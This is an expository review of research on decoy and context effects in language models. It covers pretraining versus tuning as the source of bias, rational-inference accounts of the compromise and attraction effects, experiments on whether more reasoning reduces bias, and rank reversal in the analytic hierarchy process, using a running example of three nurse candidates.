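During pretraining, before any tuning, a model learns to predict a very large body of text. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) asked whether pretraining or tuning matters more for a model's biases. They tuned two models with public training data, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. They repeated each combination with three random seeds and scored the tuned models on 32 biases.

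Models tuned on Flan should have similar biases whichever base they started from if the biases come from instruction data, while the OLMo models should have similar biases whatever their instruction data if the biases come from pretraining. The researchers compared the two groupings with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when each model resembles its own group more than the other. The score was 0.104 for grouping by pretrained model, 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random grouping. The researchers found the same pattern in six versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other teams had tuned.

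The grouping is real but loose, with a silhouette score of only 0.104. Individual biases also varied a lot by chance. OLMo's preference for the status quo scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 in three runs on the same data. OLMo and T5 also have different architectures, so "pretraining" in this comparison includes architecture as well as training text.

The 32 biases include the preference for sure prizes and the believability bias from the earlier paper, but not the decoy effect, so the conclusion that biases come mainly from pretraining extends to decoys only by analogy. That conclusion also contradicts the earlier paper less than it seems to, because tuning could strengthen a tendency from pretraining.

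Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, found this kind of division of labour for a different context effect. They added hints such as "I think the answer is B" to multiple-choice questions and counted how often a model switched from a correct answer to the wrong one in the hint. They traced the switches to attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one place in the prompt to another. In three of five models, resetting eight heads to their state without the hint undid 69% to 92% of the switches, while resetting eight random heads undid at most 8%.

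Those heads already exist in pretrained models. Most pretrained models that Gupta and colleagues tested followed hints in plain text but rarely did so in the chat format that assistants use. Tuning the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a hint, made it follow hints in chat format at least as often as a version tuned on 939,000 examples. The last stage of training, reinforcement learning, strengthened the effect of hints in 12 of 13 comparisons.

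A hint recommends an answer and a decoy doesn't, so the same heads may have nothing to do with decoys. The study still gives a reason to distrust simple comparisons of models before and after tuning. In chat format, pretrained models rarely answered correctly, so a hint had few correct answers to change. Tuning seemed to make four of six model families more susceptible to hints, but in plain text the increase disappeared or reversed in three of those four. The untuned models in *Instructed to Bias* may likewise have had low decoy scores partly because they could not do the task. The paper also measured the two groups differently, using the probability of each possible answer for the untuned models and the written choice for the tuned ones.

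Models could also learn people's biases from their ratings. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues that biased judgments become part of the reward model, the program that learns to predict which answers raters prefer. Raters might like a recommendation of A that points out its advantage over C, much as Simonson's students found a dominating option easy to justify. Training would then reward models for making that argument. This is plausible, but none of these studies tested it for decoys.

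### What a shop's shelf says about campers

IIA assumes that a chooser learns nothing about the existing options when another is added. But shops don't stock products at random, so a buyer can learn from what is on the shelf. Wernerfelt (1995) uses this to defend the compromise effect in *A Rational Reconstruction of the Compromise Effect*. As *Extending Compromise Effect Models* summarises the argument, buyers are unsure how much they value a given level of an attribute but surer how their tastes compare with other people's.

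Suppose someone buying a tent camps about as often as most campers, and in about as much rain, but doesn't know how much rain a waterproof rating of 3,000 millimetres can handle. The shop sells a $120 tent rated 2,000 and a $200 tent rated 3,000. An average camper would want a tent in the middle of the range, but neither of these is in the middle, so the buyer picks at random. Then the shop adds a $320 tent rated 5,000. If shops stock what campers need, the tent rated 3,000 now looks like the one for an average camper, so the buyer chooses it.

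Its probability of being chosen has risen from 50% to 100%, which violates regularity, but the buyer has made no mistake. If the shop had instead added a $70 tent rated 1,000, the same reasoning would have favoured the tent rated 2,000.

The argument depends on why the extra tent is there. *Contextual Inference in Markets* (Kamenica, 2008) treats the product line as the choice of a firm that knows its customers draw such inferences. Context still carries useful information, and customers still rationally violate the textbook rules. But the firm has a reason to stock a premium loss leader, an expensive product of needlessly high quality that helps to sell the others. A buyer who assumed that every product line simply reflected what campers want would overpay.

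A shift caused by a dominated option is harder to defend in this way than one caused by an extreme option. A $438 phone with a rating of 60 may suggest that people will pay that much for such a rating, which makes the $350 phone look like good value. But no informed buyer would choose the $438 phone over the $350 one, so it may only suggest that someone padded the list.

A crowded list might also make quality seem more important. Bertini and Wathieu report that people offered a dense set of alternatives will pay more for high-quality products and less for low-quality ones. They attribute this to people learning from the market that others care about the differences. That would help expensive targets more than cheap ones, which is the pattern for GPT-4 and Mistral Instruct in *Instructed to Bias*. Flan-T5 shows the reverse pattern, and the results for the other two models may have a simpler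 explanation. If they mostly chose the cheap option before the decoy was added, only the expensive one had much room to gain.

In people, inference seems to explain much of the effect but not all of it. Zettelmeyer, Prelec and Wernerfelt (1997), in *The Role of Inference in Context Effects*, ran a standard context-effect experiment and asked participants where they thought the available products fell on a scale from cheap and low-quality to expensive and high-quality. From those answers they predicted how large the effect would be if inference were its only cause. The prediction accounted for two thirds of the average effect and about half of its variation across product categories.

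### Learning from a comparison

A decoy can also be informative without any market behind it. Dean, Enke and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Points as Information*, model a chooser who doesn't know what an option is worth but can tell whether it is better than something else. In the simplest version, the chooser compares an option whose estimated value has uncertainty σ with a reference point of known value. If the estimate was level with the reference point, learning that the option is better raises it by about 0.8σ. In a list, the target can gain in this way from beating the decoy on each attribute. The gain disappears as σ shrinks to zero, because a chooser who knows what everything is worth learns nothing from the comparison.

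People can be uncertain about their arithmetic as well as their tastes. Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016) argue that when people can calculate expected values only roughly, reversing a preference because of an added option can maximise expected value.

The nurse example shows how this might work. Suppose a hurried recruiter's rough totals are 9 years for A, 9 for B and 7 for C, with independent, bell-shaped errors, and the recruiter can see for certain that A beats C. Knowing this raises the best estimate of A's total to about 10.1 if the typical error is 3 years, or about 9.1 if it is 1 year. C has more patient care than B, so the recruiter can't be sure that B beats C, and B's estimate stays at 9. A recruiter who adds 3 and 6 correctly gets 9 whether or not C is on the list.

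So the shift can be the best guess of a chooser who calculates badly and still be wrong under the employer's rule. This explanation is similar to the view that models err because they reason too little, except that here the shortcut is sensible.

### When the shift is an error

The inference argument works when the chooser could learn something from the decoy that the prompt leaves open. "Find me a good phone" gives no budget and no exchange rate between dollars and rating points, so the model has to guess them. If the user compiled the list, two expensive phones out of three are some evidence that the user is willing to pay more, and a shift towards the $350 phone may be what the user wants. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) similarly propose in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* that models infer a user's preferences from context. The prompts in *Instructed to Bias* gave no weights either, so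 a positive score there does not by itself prove a mistake.

The argument fails when the prompt gives every relevant attribute value and the weight of each attribute. The hiring study comes close to this. Its prompt listed the candidates' qualifications and described them as equally important, which left no preference to infer from C, yet both models still favoured the target. The size of GPT-4's shift also depended heavily on the order of the candidates. This is hard to explain as learning about the applicant pool, because reordering three names adds no information about it.

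The shift could be reasonable under one reading of "equally important." The natural reading is that a year of one kind of experience is worth a year of the other, but the phrase could also mean that the gap between the worst and best candidates matters equally on each qualification. Suppose a recruiter scores each qualification from 0 for the lowest value on the list to 1 for the highest. With only A (3 and 6 years) and B (6 and 3) on the list, each totals 1. Adding C (2 and 5) reduces the lowest value for clinical decision-making, the first qualification, from 3 to 2, so A's 3 years now score 0.25 instead of 0. A then totals 1.25 and B still totals 1.

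Here, careful arithmetic produces an attraction effect. The same scoring ties A and B when the third nurse has 2 years of each kind of experience, much as the hiring study found. There is no evidence that either model scored candidates this way, but a prompt can rule it out by stating that a year of experience counts the same whichever kind it is.

Under the hospital's rule, any systematic change in the ratio of A choices to B choices is an error. The harm depends on how close the candidates are. A and B have equal totals, so hiring A does the hospital no harm. If B had 7 years of clinical decision-making instead of 6, B would be better by a year, and a decoy that led the model to choose A would leave the hospital with the weaker nurse.

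A vague request doesn't make every shift in choice reasonable. Choosing the dominated option, as Flan-T5 sometimes did, makes sense only if a higher price signals some quality that the rating leaves out. A shift also isn't reasonable if a seller designed the list to produce it for its own benefit, so an assistant that treats the list as a guide to the user's taste should first consider who made it.

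### What written reasoning should change

If the shift is a trained habit, chain-of-thought should not reliably remove it, because the same trained model writes the steps. This prediction is loose, because the habit might be tied to the short-answer format, as hint-following was tied to the chat format in the work of Gupta and colleagues, and writing out steps might then avoid it. Training a model to reason could also make it more sensitive to context. In one pipeline that Gupta and colleagues studied, the reinforcement learning stage that strengthened the effect of hints rewarded answers that a program could check, though they measured the effect on direct answers. A better test of the habit would hold the amount of reasoning fixed and compare versions of one model from successive stages of training.

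The inference argument makes a more specific prediction, that the effect of reasoning should depend on the prompt. If the request is vague, a model that reasons first should keep the shift or even enlarge it, and its written steps should mention what the list suggests about the user or the market. If the prompt gives fixed weights and a scale, reasoning should remove the shift, since the model can calculate the totals and has nothing left to infer. Telling the model that a computer picked the options at random should shrink the shift in both cases.

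If rough arithmetic caused the shift, the shift would also shrink when a model wrote out its sums, but what remained should be smaller in models that add more accurately. An experimenter could give a model the same three nurses with and without stated weights, and ask it to answer each version both directly and after written reasoning. If the shift remained when the weights were fixed and the sums were correct, that would suggest a trained habit, or reasons that the model wrote to fit a choice it already favoured.

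## Whether more reasoning makes the shift smaller

No published experiment seems to both add a dominated option to a list and vary how much the model reasons before it chooses. Decoy tests usually require direct answers, as Valkanova and Yordanov's did. *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation* (2025), which covers the decoy effect among other biases, uses a prompt that tells the model to answer "with only the letter of your choice". Halimeh and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that nobody had yet examined how reasoning effort changes a model's response to different kinds of nudge, which is a change in how options are presented that steers a choice without ruling anything out.

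Researchers have varied the reasoning in tests of other context effects, though, and three large tests appeared in September and October 2026. They examine whether reasoning weakens the influence of other parts of the prompt, such as an irrelevant number, a reason for shopping or a preselected product. None adds a dominated option, so none measures an attraction effect. Their results differ in direction, and the differences between them help in guessing how reasoning would change a decoy's effect.

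### A thinking budget and the thinking done

If models are biased because they reason too little, their biases should shrink as they think for longer. Obada Kraishan's *The Long Road to the Same Answer* tests this prediction on 30 management scenarios from an existing benchmark, five for each of six biases. The biases were anchoring (making estimates that are pulled towards a number in the prompt), framing (choosing differently when the same outcomes are described as gains or as losses), loss aversion, escalation of commitment (sticking with a failing plan because of what it has already cost), availability (judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind) and confirmation bias.

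Each scenario had a neutral version and a version with the manipulation, and the models answered both on a scale of 7 or 11 points. The bias score is

score = k × (mean answer with the manipulation − mean answer without it) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of points on the scale and k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a move in the direction in which people err. A move of one step on an 11-point scale scores 0.1.

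The models came from four families. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 ran with thinking off and on. DeepSeek-R1 and the thinking version of Qwen3 always think before answering, so Kraishan compared them with non-thinking models from the same families, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 Instruct. Each model answered every prompt ten times at each setting, for a total of 12,350 calls. The table gives the average number of reasoning tokens the thinking models used at each budget.

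| Budget | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

The budget limited only Claude's thinking, and Claude never came close to using up the larger budgets. Kraishan sent the requests through a service that connects to many companies' models, and for GPT-5.1 the service converted all three positive budgets into the same amount of thinking. Judging by the budgets alone, GPT-5.1 would seem to have thought up to eight times as long at one setting as at another. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the 1,024-token budget in 79% of its answers. Kraishan therefore analysed the tokens each model used instead of the budget it received.

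When the direction of the shift is ignored, the reasoning model was slightly more biased than its comparator in all four families, by 0.015 to 0.056. The average difference was +0.031, which chance could easily produce (p = .157). Kraishan concludes only that there is no sign of a benefit. But the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.010 to +0.074, and the non-reasoning models typically scored around 0.25, so reasoning probably doesn't reduce the shift by more than a few percent on these scenarios.

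Bias also did not fall as a model used more tokens. Claude is the cleanest test, because the same model went from no reasoning to about 800 tokens, and its bias stayed about the same. GPT-5.1 became slightly more biased, but it effectively had only two settings, so that result compares some thinking with none.

Averaging over the six biases could hide a benefit. Only anchoring ran in the human direction. Framing ran the opposite way in all seven models, with an average score of −0.336, and loss aversion averaged −0.586, though its results varied widely across the five scenarios. Kraishan points out that a chooser who maximised expected value would produce the loss aversion result. If that is what happened, a model that calculated better after thinking would have scored as *more* biased. But averaging can't explain everything, because Kraishan also tested each bias separately and found that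 none of the six responded reliably to the number of tokens. With five scenarios per bias, those tests could still miss a modest effect.

When Kraishan told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering, their anchoring fell on all five scenarios (p = .057). The average fall was 0.015, roughly a tenth of the average anchoring score of 0.163, though DeepSeek-V3's anchoring rose. The effect is small and the evidence for it is limited, but the instruction took only one line and changed what the models wrote. A larger reasoning budget, which could change only how much they wrote, had no comparable effect.

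These results can't show how very long reasoning affects the shift, because the models stopped well before their larger budgets ran out, and no model averaged more than about 3,400 tokens on any scenario.

### Information in the cue

A manipulation sometimes gives the model useful information. Sun and colleagues asked models to choose between a cheaper and a better version of the same product, such as a chef's knife. A cue before each question made the purchase sound like a pleasure or a chore. In one pair of cues, the user had earned a small reward or was making an ordinary purchase. In another, the user was paying with a gift card or from a checking account. They used about 140,000 questions, including versions with altered prices and descriptions. Neither of the two options in a question dominated the other, because the better product always cost more.

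All twelve models chose the better product more often after a pleasure cue than after a practical one, on average more than twice as often. To test the effect of reasoning, Sun and colleagues ran four Qwen 3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, in thinking mode with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Thinking did not reduce the effect of the cues, and significantly increased it in the 8-billion and 14-billion models.

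The comparison is flawed because thinking was not the only thing that changed. Sun and colleagues took the likeliest answer when thinking was off but sampled answers with some randomness when it was on. The randomness probably didn't cause the increase, since it usually blurs a difference between two conditions.

A larger shift isn't obviously worse here, because someone who calls a purchase a treat has given a reason to spend more, and a careful assistant should take that into account. The treat cue raised purchases of the better product by 248% relative to its practical counterpart, the largest increase of any cue. The gift card raised them by 36%, the smallest increase. It gave the user little reason to spend more, since any unspent balance stayed on the card. This ordering would be expected if the models used the cues as information about the user, although the gift card should then have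 had almost no effect.

Thinking also changed how the models weighed price against quality. When an explicit cue said that the user was focused on why the product would improve the experience, all four Qwen models became less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality in thinking mode, as the theory of human choice predicts. Without thinking, not all of them did. With the other, less explicit cues, the effect of thinking on these weights was very inconsistent.

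Halimeh and colleagues compared two cues in the same shopping task. They had 3,600 agents buy groceries for a meal with friends, choosing one of two products in each of six categories. In some shops, one product in each category was already selected. In others, one product carried a label saying that it had the highest customer satisfaction in its category. Half of the agents ran with reasoning off and half with high reasoning effort. A preliminary test confirmed that this setting had an effect, with accuracy at counting letters in words rising from 80.3% to 99.3%.

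The researchers steered half the agents towards one set of products and half towards the other, so agents that ignored the cues would pick the favoured product half the time.

| Shop | Favoured product chosen, no reasoning | Favoured product chosen, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | about 50% | about 50% |
| Preselected product | 92% | 86% |
| Highest customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

High reasoning roughly halved the odds of keeping the preselected product and multiplied the odds of choosing the product with the satisfaction label by 1.71. These odds ratios exaggerate the changes. With high reasoning, agents still chose the preselected product 36 percentage points more often than chance, and the effect of the satisfaction label grew by only 2 percentage points because it was already near its maximum.

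Halimeh and colleagues explain this with dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking from slow deliberation. A preselected product benefits when the chooser deliberates less, because keeping it takes no effort. A satisfaction label works only on someone who reads it and considers what it means, so more deliberation should strengthen its effect. A simpler explanation is that a satisfaction label is much stronger evidence that a product is good than a preselected box is, so an agent that reasons well should rely more on the label and less on the box.

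The two explanations lead to different predictions for the nurses. On the dual-process explanation, more reasoning could strengthen the decoy's effect, because candidate C affects the choice only if the recruiter compares C with the others. But an agent that keeps only useful evidence should discard C, because C adds no evidence about A or B when the prompt specifies how to weigh them. An experiment with satisfaction labels that the agent knows to be random would help separate the two explanations, but Halimeh and colleagues did not run one.

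Following a cue can also be beneficial. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, gave eight models a game in which each basket holds a hidden mix of prizes worth different numbers of points. In most versions, players lose 2 points for each cell they look at. Some rounds offered a default basket, the one with the most prizes regardless of their value. People ended up with this basket about half of the time when it wasn't offered as the default and 88% of the time when it was. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and the reasoning model o3-mini took it every time it was offered.

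Chain-of-thought prompting changed some choices but did not remove this sensitivity. The models were more susceptible than people but did at least as well, because the default was usually a good basket. GPT-4o's average score rose from 162.7 points without the default to 179.5 with it, while people's rose from 160.9 to 174.9.

The same study also tested adding an option. After the player had picked one of five baskets, the game sometimes offered a sixth and revealed its largest cell. People switched to it 34% of the time, while o3-mini, which had accepted every default, switched 15% of the time. All the models took some of these offers, sometimes even when the new basket was worse than their first choice. Cherep and colleagues measured how often players took the sixth basket, whereas a decoy test would measure whether it changed how players chose among the first five.

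*AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, which describes later work on the same subject, reports that recent reasoning models can reduce this sensitivity to the human level in some configurations, but inconsistently and with substantial computation.

### Larger and smaller models

The averages in the grocery experiment combine very different results from individual models. High reasoning cut the share of preselected products that Gemini 3.5 Flash kept from 84% to 48%, eliminating the effect, but the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite changed much less. With the satisfaction label, high reasoning had the opposite effect on GPT-5.4-mini, raising its choices of the labelled product from 91% to 99%. It produced no such increase in the larger GPT-5.4.

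Halimeh and colleagues describe a general pattern in which reasoning helps larger models resist a default and makes smaller ones more responsive to social cues. They call this pattern tentative because they did not predict it. A ceiling effect may explain part of it, since the larger models already followed the satisfaction label almost every time without reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the labelled product 100% of the time with and without reasoning, so reasoning could not have strengthened the label's effect.

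Size alone doesn't predict how much a model responds to context. In Sun and colleagues' shopping questions, the two largest Qwen 3 models responded less to the cues than the two smallest, but the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 responded about three times as much as the 4-billion version. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, at their default medium reasoning, responded more than the largest Qwen model did without thinking.

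*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) allows a closer comparison because its 45 models, from 2025 and earlier, include ordinary and reasoning models of the same size. It tests eight biases, but not the decoy effect. The researchers wrote 220 scenarios with psychologists, turned them into 27,500 prompts with varying amounts of detail, and collected more than 2.8 million answers. A model's resistance score is the share of its answers that did not show the bias being tested.

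They report that reasoning models were less affected by framing than ordinary models of similar size, but showed no comparable gain on other biases. The pattern is less clear in the scores for individual models. The table compares Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models with reasoning models that DeepSeek made by training Qwen models on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Overattribution is the tendency to explain people's behavior by their character instead of their circumstances.

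| Size in parameters | Framing: ordinary → reasoning | Confirmation: ordinary → reasoning | Overattribution: ordinary → reasoning | Average of all eight biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.36 → 0.69 | 0.95 → 0.70 | 0.60 → 0.43 | 0.61 → 0.61 |
| 14 billion | 0.37 → 0.83 | 1.00 → 0.97 | 0.63 → 0.44 | 0.66 → 0.71 |
| 32 billion | 0.60 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.58 → 0.69 | 0.69 → 0.78 |

The reasoning models were less affected by framing at every size. At 7 billion parameters, the reasoning model did worse on confirmation bias and overattribution, which cancelled the gain. At 32 billion, it did better on seven of the eight biases and only slightly worse on availability. That fits the idea that reasoning helps models that are already competent and can mislead weaker ones. But the comparison covers only three pairs of models, and the reasoning models were trained differently, so reasoning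 before the answer may not be the whole cause.

OpenAI's models give less reason to expect an overall benefit from reasoning. The reasoning model o4-mini averaged 0.822, and the ordinary GPT-4.1 averaged 0.821. o4-mini resisted framing better (0.94 against 0.81) and overattribution worse (0.66 against 0.89). These models aren't a matched pair, but an experimenter who had tested only one of those biases would have confidently concluded either that reasoning helps or that it hurts.

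### When there is an answer to find

Reasoning greatly reduced framing effects in the 45-model study but did nothing to reduce them in Kraishan's. Part of the reason may be that the two studies asked different kinds of question. Knipper and colleagues illustrate framing with two equally qualified surgeons, one with an 11% mortality rate and the other with an 83% success rate. The first succeeds 89% of the time, though the second sounds better. A model that writes out this one subtraction should choose correctly.

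Kraishan measured whether a model's rating on a scale moved when the wording changed, and counted a move in either direction as bias. In the 45-model study, a model that overcorrected for the usual human error would have counted as resistant, as would one that gave an unrelated answer. Kraishan notes that the findings are compatible, because in both studies the models failed to respond to framing as people do. The studies differ mainly in whether responding in the opposite way counts as a success.

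Other work supports the idea that reasoning helps when there is something to calculate. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' choices follow four axioms of rational choice. One of these, transitivity, requires a model that prefers A to B and B to C to also prefer A to C. Across several model families and sizes, models that think before answering followed the axioms more consistently than models that don't. Another of the axioms, independence, requires a preference between two gambles to stay the same when both are mixed with the same third gamble. This is different from IIA, so the results don't show that thinking models ignore an option added to a list.

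With thinking on, a small Qwen3 model took a gamble almost exactly when the gamble's average payout was higher than the sure amount on offer. But when the prompt told the same model to act as a frightened person, it almost never gambled, however good the odds. Tak and colleagues argue that the mechanisms that make thinking models more rational also make them more sensitive to emotional prompts. However, their fear prompt explicitly asked the model to play a part, so complying wasn't clearly an error, and the prompt was a much stronger influence than adding a third option to a list.

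Reasoning can also complicate an easy choice. Tak and colleagues print the reasoning of a Qwen3 model asked whether it would prefer to receive $20 or $30. The model wrote that $30 is more, but also that an AI can't receive money. After going back and forth several times, it wrote that it would answer "Indifferent", then gave $30 as its final answer. This single example shows that a model's final answer can differ from the conclusion of its written reasoning, even on an easy question.

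Listing the answer options can hurt a model's performance even when a question has a right answer. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, models took a test about what characters in a story believe, with and without answer options. Models that reasoned did substantially better without the options, while Qwen3-8B without reasoning fell from 55.7% to 51.0% when they were removed. The options can't be removed when the task is to choose among them, as when a recruiter has to choose between three nurses.

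In the nurse example, A and B are tied, so correct addition can't settle the choice. If B had a seventh year of clinical decision-making, B would be the right answer, and a model that added correctly would choose B whether or not C applied. Reasoning therefore ought to help most in cases where a decoy could do real harm. It could easily show no benefit in the usual laboratory design, which deliberately makes the target and the competitor equally attractive.

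### Larger shifts and noisier choices

Reasoning can change a bias score without changing how much influence the irrelevant feature has, for example by making choices more or less random. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) asked six models whether they would accept sums from €0.10 to €1,000 in return for an inconvenience such as a longer wait. Chain-of-thought prompting consistently lowered the models' valuations. In all six models, it also blurred the boundary between accepted and refused offers.

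In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, chain-of-thought generally made choices between investments more deterministic, though its effect on the models' caution about risk was mixed. The tasks may explain the difference, because a model can calculate with expected return and risk, but there is no formula for the price of standing in a queue.

Many models of choice include a scale parameter κ that captures this. If d is the advantage in value that A has over B, A's share of the choices between the two is

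1 / (1 + e^(−κd))

Suppose A and B are equally good until a decoy gives A an advantage of 0.4. If κ is 1, A's share rises from 50% to 60%. If reasoning makes the model more decisive and raises κ to 3, the same advantage takes A's share to 77%. The bias score rises from 10 points to 27, although the decoy's effect on value is the same. A model that became less decisive would have a smaller score and would seem to have overcome the bias.

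Whether reasoning appears to make a model more stable can also depend on whether researchers count significant effects or measure their size. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B make choices in an experiment about countries while the prompt described different settings in which the model might be working. The setting had a significant effect in 41 of 60 tests without reasoning and in 22 of 60 with up to 768 tokens of reasoning. But the effects were larger with reasoning, and fewer were significant because reasoning increased the noise even more than it increased the effects.

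A bias score is a difference from a baseline, so it can also grow because the baseline moved. In Pradhan and Goley's workplace chats, an analyst influenced a model's estimate more when the message described a plausible method than when it gave few details. The gap on their influence index was 0.53 with thinking and 0.48 without for Claude Sonnet, 0.50 and 0.48 for Opus, and 0.33 and 0.35 for Haiku. Thinking made a larger difference for Qwen, whose gap rose from 0.11 to 0.24.

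Thinking lowered the bare message's influence on Qwen by 0.14 but did not change the analyst's influence when the message included a plausible method. The gap between the two widened because Qwen was less influenced by a claim with little support, so the gap alone could wrongly suggest that thinking made Qwen more susceptible to influence.

The same could happen with the nurses. If reasoning made a model choose A less often when only A and B applied, but didn't change how often it chose A when C applied too, the bias score would rise even though the model chose A no more often in either case. Researchers who test decoys with and without reasoning should therefore report each candidate's share with and without C, as well as the difference.

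## Whether it matters what the model is told to work out

Kraishan's one-line instruction to restate the numbers in a prompt reduced anchoring slightly, but extra reasoning tokens did not. An older slot-machine experiment gives stronger evidence that what a model works out before choosing may matter more than how long it takes.

### Eight slot machines

In *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) adapted a gambling task that psychologists had already used with people. The task has eight slot machines in four fixed pairs. The average payouts are $15 and $18 in the first pair, $21 and $24 in the second, $27 and $30 in the third, and $33 and $36 in the fourth. Individual payouts vary by about a dollar around the average.

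In the learning phase, the model chose from each pair five times, and the prompt then showed what both machines had paid. Every later prompt repeated the full record. In the transfer phase, the model chose once from each of the 28 possible pairs, most of them new, and got no further payouts.

The revealing choices are between the $21 machine, which nearly always paid less than its old partner, and the $18 machine, which nearly always paid more. A player who looked at the payouts would pick the $21 machine, while a player who remembered only which machine in each pair usually paid more would pick the $18 machine and earn $3 less a turn.

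In the baseline version, the model had to name a machine without explaining its choice. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, which was also swayed by the decoy in the hiring study, picked the $21 machine over the $18 one in 5 of 30 runs. It did much better when the gap was larger, picking a $27 machine over the $18 one 80% of the time. Hayes and colleagues then tried four other prompts. The table gives the share of runs in which each model picked the $21 machine over the $18 one.

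| Prompt | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: name a machine | 17% | 50% |
| Rate your feelings about each machine from 1 to 7 | 30% | 60% |
| Estimate how many dollars each machine would pay | 97% | 80% |
| Record worded as comparisons between partners | 3% | 13% |
| Record with each payout on its own line | 87% | 50% |

The second and third prompts are the most useful comparison, because both had the model write a number for each machine before choosing, in steps of about the same length. Asking for dollar estimates nearly removed the bias, while asking for ratings of feelings had little effect. The ratings favoured the machines that had beaten their old partners, so they showed the same bias.

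In the fourth prompt, the record also included comparisons, such as that a machine had paid "4 dollars more than" its partner. The model could have worked these out from the two payouts, but with this wording Llama 2 picked the $18 machine over the $33 one in 24 of 30 runs. A model reasoning about the nurses may well write the same kind of comparison between A and C itself.

The context effect here comes from past pairings, not from an option added to the list. One machine in each pair was also better, so an estimate in dollars settled the choice. The results come from 30 runs of two models from 2023. Two others, GPT-3.5 Turbo and a smaller Llama 2, were excluded because they learned the task too poorly. A similar instruction to think about expected winnings reduced people's bias but did not eliminate it.

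### Scoring three nurses

For the nurses, the closest equivalent to estimating dollars is adding up years, which rules out C with 7 but leaves A and B tied at 9. A prompt that lets the model report the tie would keep C from affecting the choice between them, but the hiring study required a single letter as the answer.

With a seventh year of clinical decision-making, B wins by 10 to 9, and the sums are enough to settle the choice.

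But "equally important" also allows the range scoring described earlier, which gives 0 to the lowest value on the list and 1 to the highest. With that scoring, the original tie breaks in A's favour, 1.25 to 1.00, once C applies.

The rule does this by changing how many points a year of experience is worth. With only A and B on the list, both qualifications range from 3 to 6 years, so a year of either is worth a third of a point. C has 2 years of clinical decision-making, which widens the range for that qualification to 4 years and reduces the value of each year to a quarter of a point. A year of patient care is still worth a third. B's 3-year lead in clinical decision-making therefore adds 0.75 points, and A's 3-year lead in patient care adds 1.

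The stronger B, with 7 and 3 years, still only ties with A at 1 each, and adding C puts A ahead by 1.20 to 1.00. A model that followed this rule with no arithmetic errors would hire the weaker nurse, and giving it more time to check its work would not change the answer.

### Rank reversal

People who design formal decision methods ran into the same problem in the 1980s. In Thomas Saaty's analytic hierarchy process, a decision-maker compares the options in pairs on each criterion. The method turns these comparisons into shares that add up to 1, then sums each option's weighted shares. *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies* (Belton and Gear, 1983) showed that adding an option could change the order of the existing ones, which is now called rank reversal.

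Mazurek and Calvo (2025), in *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*, credit Belton and Gear with showing that adding a dominated or nearly identical option can reverse the ranking of the others. This happens because the shares are scaled to add up to 1 across the whole list, so even a clearly inferior option changes every other option's share.

Schoner (1991), in *Relative Priority Shifts and Rank Reversals in AHP*, works through a case very close to the nurses. Two options tie on two equally weighted criteria. Adding a third option that the second one dominates puts the first ahead, 23/60 to 21/60. The dominating option therefore falls behind, which is the opposite of an attraction effect.

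The same happens with the nurses if a model divides each candidate's years by the total for all candidates. C has 5 years of patient care and only 2 of clinical decision-making, so adding C reduces A's share of the patient care years more than B's share of the clinical decision-making years. The table compares four rules, with A's score before B's in each cell.

| Rule | A and B | A, B and C | A and stronger B | A, stronger B and C |
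|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the years | 9 / 9 | 9 / 9 | 9 / 10 | 9 / 10 |
| Scale from lowest to highest | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.25 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.20 / 1.00 |
| Divide by the total, then average | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.35 / 0.38 | 0.48 / 0.52 | 0.34 / 0.40 |
| Divide by the best, then add | 1.50 / 1.50 | 1.50 / 1.50 | 1.43 / 1.50 | 1.43 / 1.50 |

With one decoy, the second rule favours A and the third favours B. An instruction to "weigh both qualifications equally" allows either rule, so it could produce an attraction effect in one model and a repulsion effect in another. Experimenters have good reason to keep the written steps, since they could read them to see which rule a model had used.

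When scores are divided by the best value, a dominated option can't change the scale, because it is never better than every other option on anything, but other options can. Holder (1990), in *Some Comments on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, rechecked a published study that used this rule to choose an operating system for British Airways from three candidates. With the third candidate removed, the one that had been narrowly behind the other led by 0.68 to 0.62. Among the nurses, adding candidate D, with 1 and 8 years, raises the best patient-care value from 6 to 8. A then scores 1.25 and B 1.38, though neither has changed.

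*The legitimacy of rank reversal* (Saaty and Vargas, 1984) disputed that this was a flaw. Mazurek and Calvo summarise it as claiming that a new option may legitimately change the decision. This resembles the argument that a model can learn something from a decoy.

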